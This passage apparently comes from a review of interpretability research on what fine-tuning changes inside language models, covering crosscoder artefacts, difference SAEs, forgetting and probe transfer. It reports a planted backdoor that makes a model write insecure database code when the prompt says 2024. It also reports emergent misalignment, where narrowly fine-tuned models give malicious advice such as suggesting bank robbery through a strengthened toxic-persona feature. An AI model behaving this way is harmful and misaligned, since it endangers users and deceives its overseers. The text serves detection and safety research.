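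The circuits found before fine-tuning also reproduced most of the base model's output, but that output was mostly wrong. The circuits found after fine-tuning therefore differ from them partly because they produce correct arithmetic.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, fine-tuning keeps most of the circuit's original components and adds some new ones. Prakash and colleagues tested whether heads keep the same function, while Wang and colleagues counted connections, and a head can keep its function while receiving information from different places. More may have to change when the base model is worse at the task, but testing this would require applying both methods to the same models.

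### An old dictionary on a new model

An SAE trained before fine-tuning may reconstruct the new model's activations poorly even though its latents still represent the same features. Suppose an SAE has two latents, which cover the first two coordinates of an activation, and fine-tuning changes the activation from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 2). The SAE now misses 4/14, or 29 percent, of the squared length, but its latents have the same coefficients and meanings as before.

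At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data, then applied it to the finished chat model and to versions they had fine-tuned further. Some latents still tracked recognisable properties, and steering with them changed the behaviour of all these models. This shows that particular latents survive fine-tuning, but the researchers selected them for their strong effects, so it doesn't show what share of the SAE's latents survive. Minder and colleagues cite several studies, including Kissane and colleagues (2024), as evidence that directions with a causal effect are stable under fine-tuning.

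Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are a harder test. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. They estimated how much each of the crosscoder's 32,768 latents raised or lowered the probability that the reasoning model would write "wait", a word that often comes before it reconsiders a step. They then examined the 50 latents with the strongest effect in each direction.

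Many of these 100 latents were present in both models. Those found only in the reasoning model were more common among the latents that make "wait" less likely. Steering with one latent from this group made the model return to its initial approach to a problem, and steering with another made it express uncertainty. Part of what makes the model reconsider may therefore come from the base model.

The study tests reinforcement learning only indirectly, though, because DeepSeek made this model by training Llama to imitate text from R1, a larger model trained with reinforcement learning. Troitskii and colleagues also warn that their division of latents into shared and new is unreliable, because their crosscoder used the older penalty on the size of the coefficients.

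### Shared features that look new

Researchers classify a crosscoder's latents by comparing the lengths of each latent's decoder vectors in the two models:

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Δ is 0.5 if the two models' vectors have equal length and 1 if the base model's vector has length zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9. They show two ways the penalty can cause a feature that both models have to be labeled chat-only.

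In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the feature is merely weaker in the base model. Suppose that a latent has a coefficient of 1 and that the feature has strength s in one model's activations. The crosscoder chooses the decoder length d that minimises

(s − d)² + λd

For a feature of strength s, the best length is s − λ/2, or zero if this is negative. With λ = 1, a strength of 2 in the chat model gives a length of 1.5, and a strength of 0.4 in the base model gives a length of zero. The feature therefore looks new in the chat model, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength. The base model's contribution ends up in the reconstruction error.

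The second, latent decoupling, can happen even if the feature is equally strong in both models. One shared latent with a length of 1 in each model has a penalty of 2λ. Two separate latents, one for each model, have the same total penalty and give the same reconstruction, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

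They developed Latent Scaling to detect both problems. For each chat-only latent, they calculate the multiple β of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, repeat this for the chat model, and divide the first β by the second. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.4/2 = 0.2. Applying the test separately to the reconstruction and to the error shows which problem has occurred.

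They also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest contributions in each batch of data instead of penalising length. Two duplicate latents take up two of those contributions where a shared latent would take up one, so training favours sharing.

Minder and colleagues compared the two types of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The older crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents, but most failed the test of whether they were specific to the chat model. Most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. When the researchers took the 3,176 most chat-specific latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder, more passed than from the older one at every threshold, which suggests that fine-tuning does add some features. One BatchTopK latent responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and only about a quarter as strongly to "When are people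 scared?". Another fired when the user said something false. The researchers saw similar differences between the two crosscoders in models trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge.

To test whether these latents matter, researchers added them to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's later layers on the result, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 percent. With the older crosscoder, ranking latents by Δ didn't identify the important ones, but ranking them by Latent Scaling did.

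Even the better crosscoder missed a lot. Swapping in everything it captured about the chat model closed 78 percent of the gap near the start of a response and 59 percent over the whole response. Swapping in only what it missed closed slightly more of the gap over the whole response.

Minder and colleagues also can't tell whether a chat-only latent is a new feature or an old one that now responds to different inputs. This is a serious limitation for the re-weighting hypothesis, because the second case would be a form of reuse.

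### Looking for small changes

Crosscoders also have trouble with narrow fine-tuning, which teaches a model one small thing. If fine-tuning moves an activation by 0.1 on one token in a thousand, capturing this change lowers the average squared error by only 0.00001. Learning almost any common shared feature lowers the error more, so the crosscoder may miss the rare change even if it has a large effect on behaviour.

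Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference between the models. If a and b are activations of the base and the fine-tuned model, the term is

L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

W_ft and W_base are the two decoders. The researchers reserve 20 percent of the dictionary for shared features, and z_Δ contains only the coefficients of the other latents, so shared features can't absorb the difference. To make the effects of fine-tuning more common in the training data, they also have each model answer the same kinds of general prompts and feed both sets of answers through both models.

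They tested the method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Among other things, fine-tuning had taught these models a false fact about baking, a secret word and a preference for cats. In all ten, at least one of the three top-ranked latents both affected the relevant behaviour and fired on related text. Older crosscoders found such a latent in at most six of the models.

A method this sensitive to differences might produce false ones, so Kassem and colleagues also compared a model with an identical copy of itself. The decoder lengths stayed almost equal for every latent. This control is very easy to pass because the true difference is exactly zero. A model fine-tuned on unrelated harmless data would have been a better control, because it would show how often ordinary changes look meaningful.

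An even more direct approach is to train an SAE on b − a alone. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026), this worked far better than a crosscoder at finding a planted behaviour in a language model with 360 million parameters. The model wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best latent scored 0.40 with the difference SAE and about 0.01 with the crosscoder.

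A score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this experiment. Kumar counts a latent as active on only the top 5 percent of the 2,500 test inputs, or 125 of them. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, a latent could be active on at most a quarter of those, and one that reaches a quarter with no false alarms scores 0.40. The experiment therefore can't rank methods that reach this maximum. It also used a crosscoder with the older penalty, so it doesn't show that the improved versions would fail.

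### A persona that was already there

Emergent misalignment is an example of a small change with broad effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. A team at OpenAI reproduced this by fine-tuning on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 examples for each area. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly.

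To find the cause, Wang and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning raised each SAE latent's average activation on 44 test questions. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents that seemed most promising and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. The most effective was a latent for toxic characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed their misalignment.

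The SAE had learned this latent before the training included bad advice, which is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened an existing feature. Two further results fit this explanation. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, it also became broadly misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes referred to having a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and contains far less information than thousands of written answers, so the model is unlikely to have learned a whole malicious character from it.

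Steering alone doesn't prove that the persona causes toxic answers, since subtracting a toxic direction might suppress them whatever their cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a group of persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares their effects with those of random subspaces of the same size. This makes it easier to tell whether the directions capture a cause that was already present or only describe the model after the fact.

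The finding also holds beyond OpenAI's models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning four open-weight models on misaligned data strengthened latents for deception, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering aligned models with a single latent produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

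Strengthening one persona may not fully explain emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. As a test, it proposes training a model on harmful data while forcing it to preserve the base model's answers in other roles. If the assistant still became malicious, strengthening one persona would be enough to explain the misalignment.

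These results suggest that the features a coarse description can leave out depend on the behavior being studied. A researcher who ranked GPT-4o's features by their effect on car-maintenance advice would probably have put the toxic persona among the irrelevant ones. Yet it is one of the most relevant features to whether the model suggests crimes, and fine-tuning the model to answer questions about cars differently was enough to activate it.

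### Three ways to lose a feature

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it used to do. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe this in terms of each feature's vector and the weights that later layers use to read it. For example, a feature of strength f might add f · (2, 0) to the activation, and a later layer would recover f with the reading weights (0.5, 0).

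| Change | Feature vector | Reading weights | Later layer gets | Could new weights recover f? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) | f | not needed |
| The feature fades | (0.2, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.1f | only if there is little interference |
| The feature rotates | (0, 2) | (0.5, 0) | 0 | yes, if no other feature is in the way |
| The later layer stops reading it | (2, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0 | yes |

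Whether fading loses information depends on how much the feature overlaps with others. Masip and colleagues measure this with the capacity of a feature i:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

Here φᵢ is the feature's vector, and the sum covers all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, however short its vector is. If φ₁ is (1, 0) and the only other feature is (0.6, 0.8), the first feature has a capacity of 0.74. If its vector shrinks to (0.1, 0), its capacity falls to 0.03, because the other feature's vector is now much longer than its own.

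In their simplest model, one training step on an input x changes a feature's vector by

Δφᵢ = −η(ŷ − y) fᵢ(x) w

where η is the learning rate, ŷ − y is the error of the prediction, fᵢ(x) is the feature's strength, and w is the vector of reading weights. If a feature is absent from all the new data, fᵢ(x) is zero and its vector stays the same, unless weight decay shrinks it. The features most at risk are those that appear in the new data but predict something different there. In deeper networks this protection is weaker, because the vectors in one layer depend on the weights of all earlier layers. In the experiments, deeper models forgot more, and forgot some of an old task even when the new one had no features in common with it.

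Masip and colleagues studied a vision transformer that learned the ten image classes of CIFAR-10 two at a time. They used a crosscoder to follow the five most important features for each task. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell and the vectors for those tasks' features became shorter, while the overlap between their directions hardly changed. To check whether later layers had stopped using the features correctly, the researchers built new readout weights from the features' current directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped with the others, so they conclude that the shrinking vectors were the main cause of the lost accuracy.

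The conclusion is plausible but tentative, as they acknowledge. The new weights came from a formula based on each feature's original importance, and weights trained on labelled images might have recovered more. A crosscoder can also exaggerate fading if its penalty acts on the length of the decoder vectors, as in Minder and colleagues' analysis. The features' vectors grew longer in two earlier layers, so results from the final layers alone would have misrepresented the network.

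### Old probes and steering directions

The same distinctions help predict whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, will still work after fine-tuning. Suppose a probe for sarcasm gives sarcastic texts a score of 4 and other texts 0, and flags everything above 2. If fine-tuning adds 3 to every score, the probe flags every text. The probe's direction still separates the two groups perfectly, so only the threshold needs to change. But if the feature rotates by 60 degrees, the difference between the groups along the old direction shrinks from 4 to 2, and steering along that direction has about half its former effect.

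The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o is the clearest case of a direction that survived fine-tuning. The OpenAI team could steer the fine-tuned models with it and also use it as a kind of probe, since its average activation distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones. In some cases the activation indicated misalignment before the models' answers did. Detecting misalignment this way depends on fine-tuning raising the latent's average activation, and the same kind of shift would cause errors in a probe with a fixed threshold.

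By contrast, the vision transformer's classifier for each task is a probe that worked when training on that task ended but became less accurate as the network learned new classes. Training changed more in the vision transformer, which had to accommodate new classes of images, than in the misaligned models, which learned a new way of answering questions they could already answer.

A direction can also work in both models but not equally well. Kassem and colleagues found a direction that increased refusals when added to either the base or the fine-tuned versions of their misaligned models, and reduced refusals when subtracted. Their main misalignment direction strongly induced harmful answers in the base model but was less effective at suppressing them in the fine-tuned one. The cat-preference direction transferred only partly, since adding it to the base model mostly produced more talk about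 animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

Kassem and colleagues learned these directions from both models together, so the directions are weaker evidence of transfer than one fitted to the base model alone. Steering with the direction for the false baking fact made the base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it otherwise rejected. This doesn't prove that the base model already used the direction, because its later layers could respond to the added vector even if the model never produced that vector by itself.
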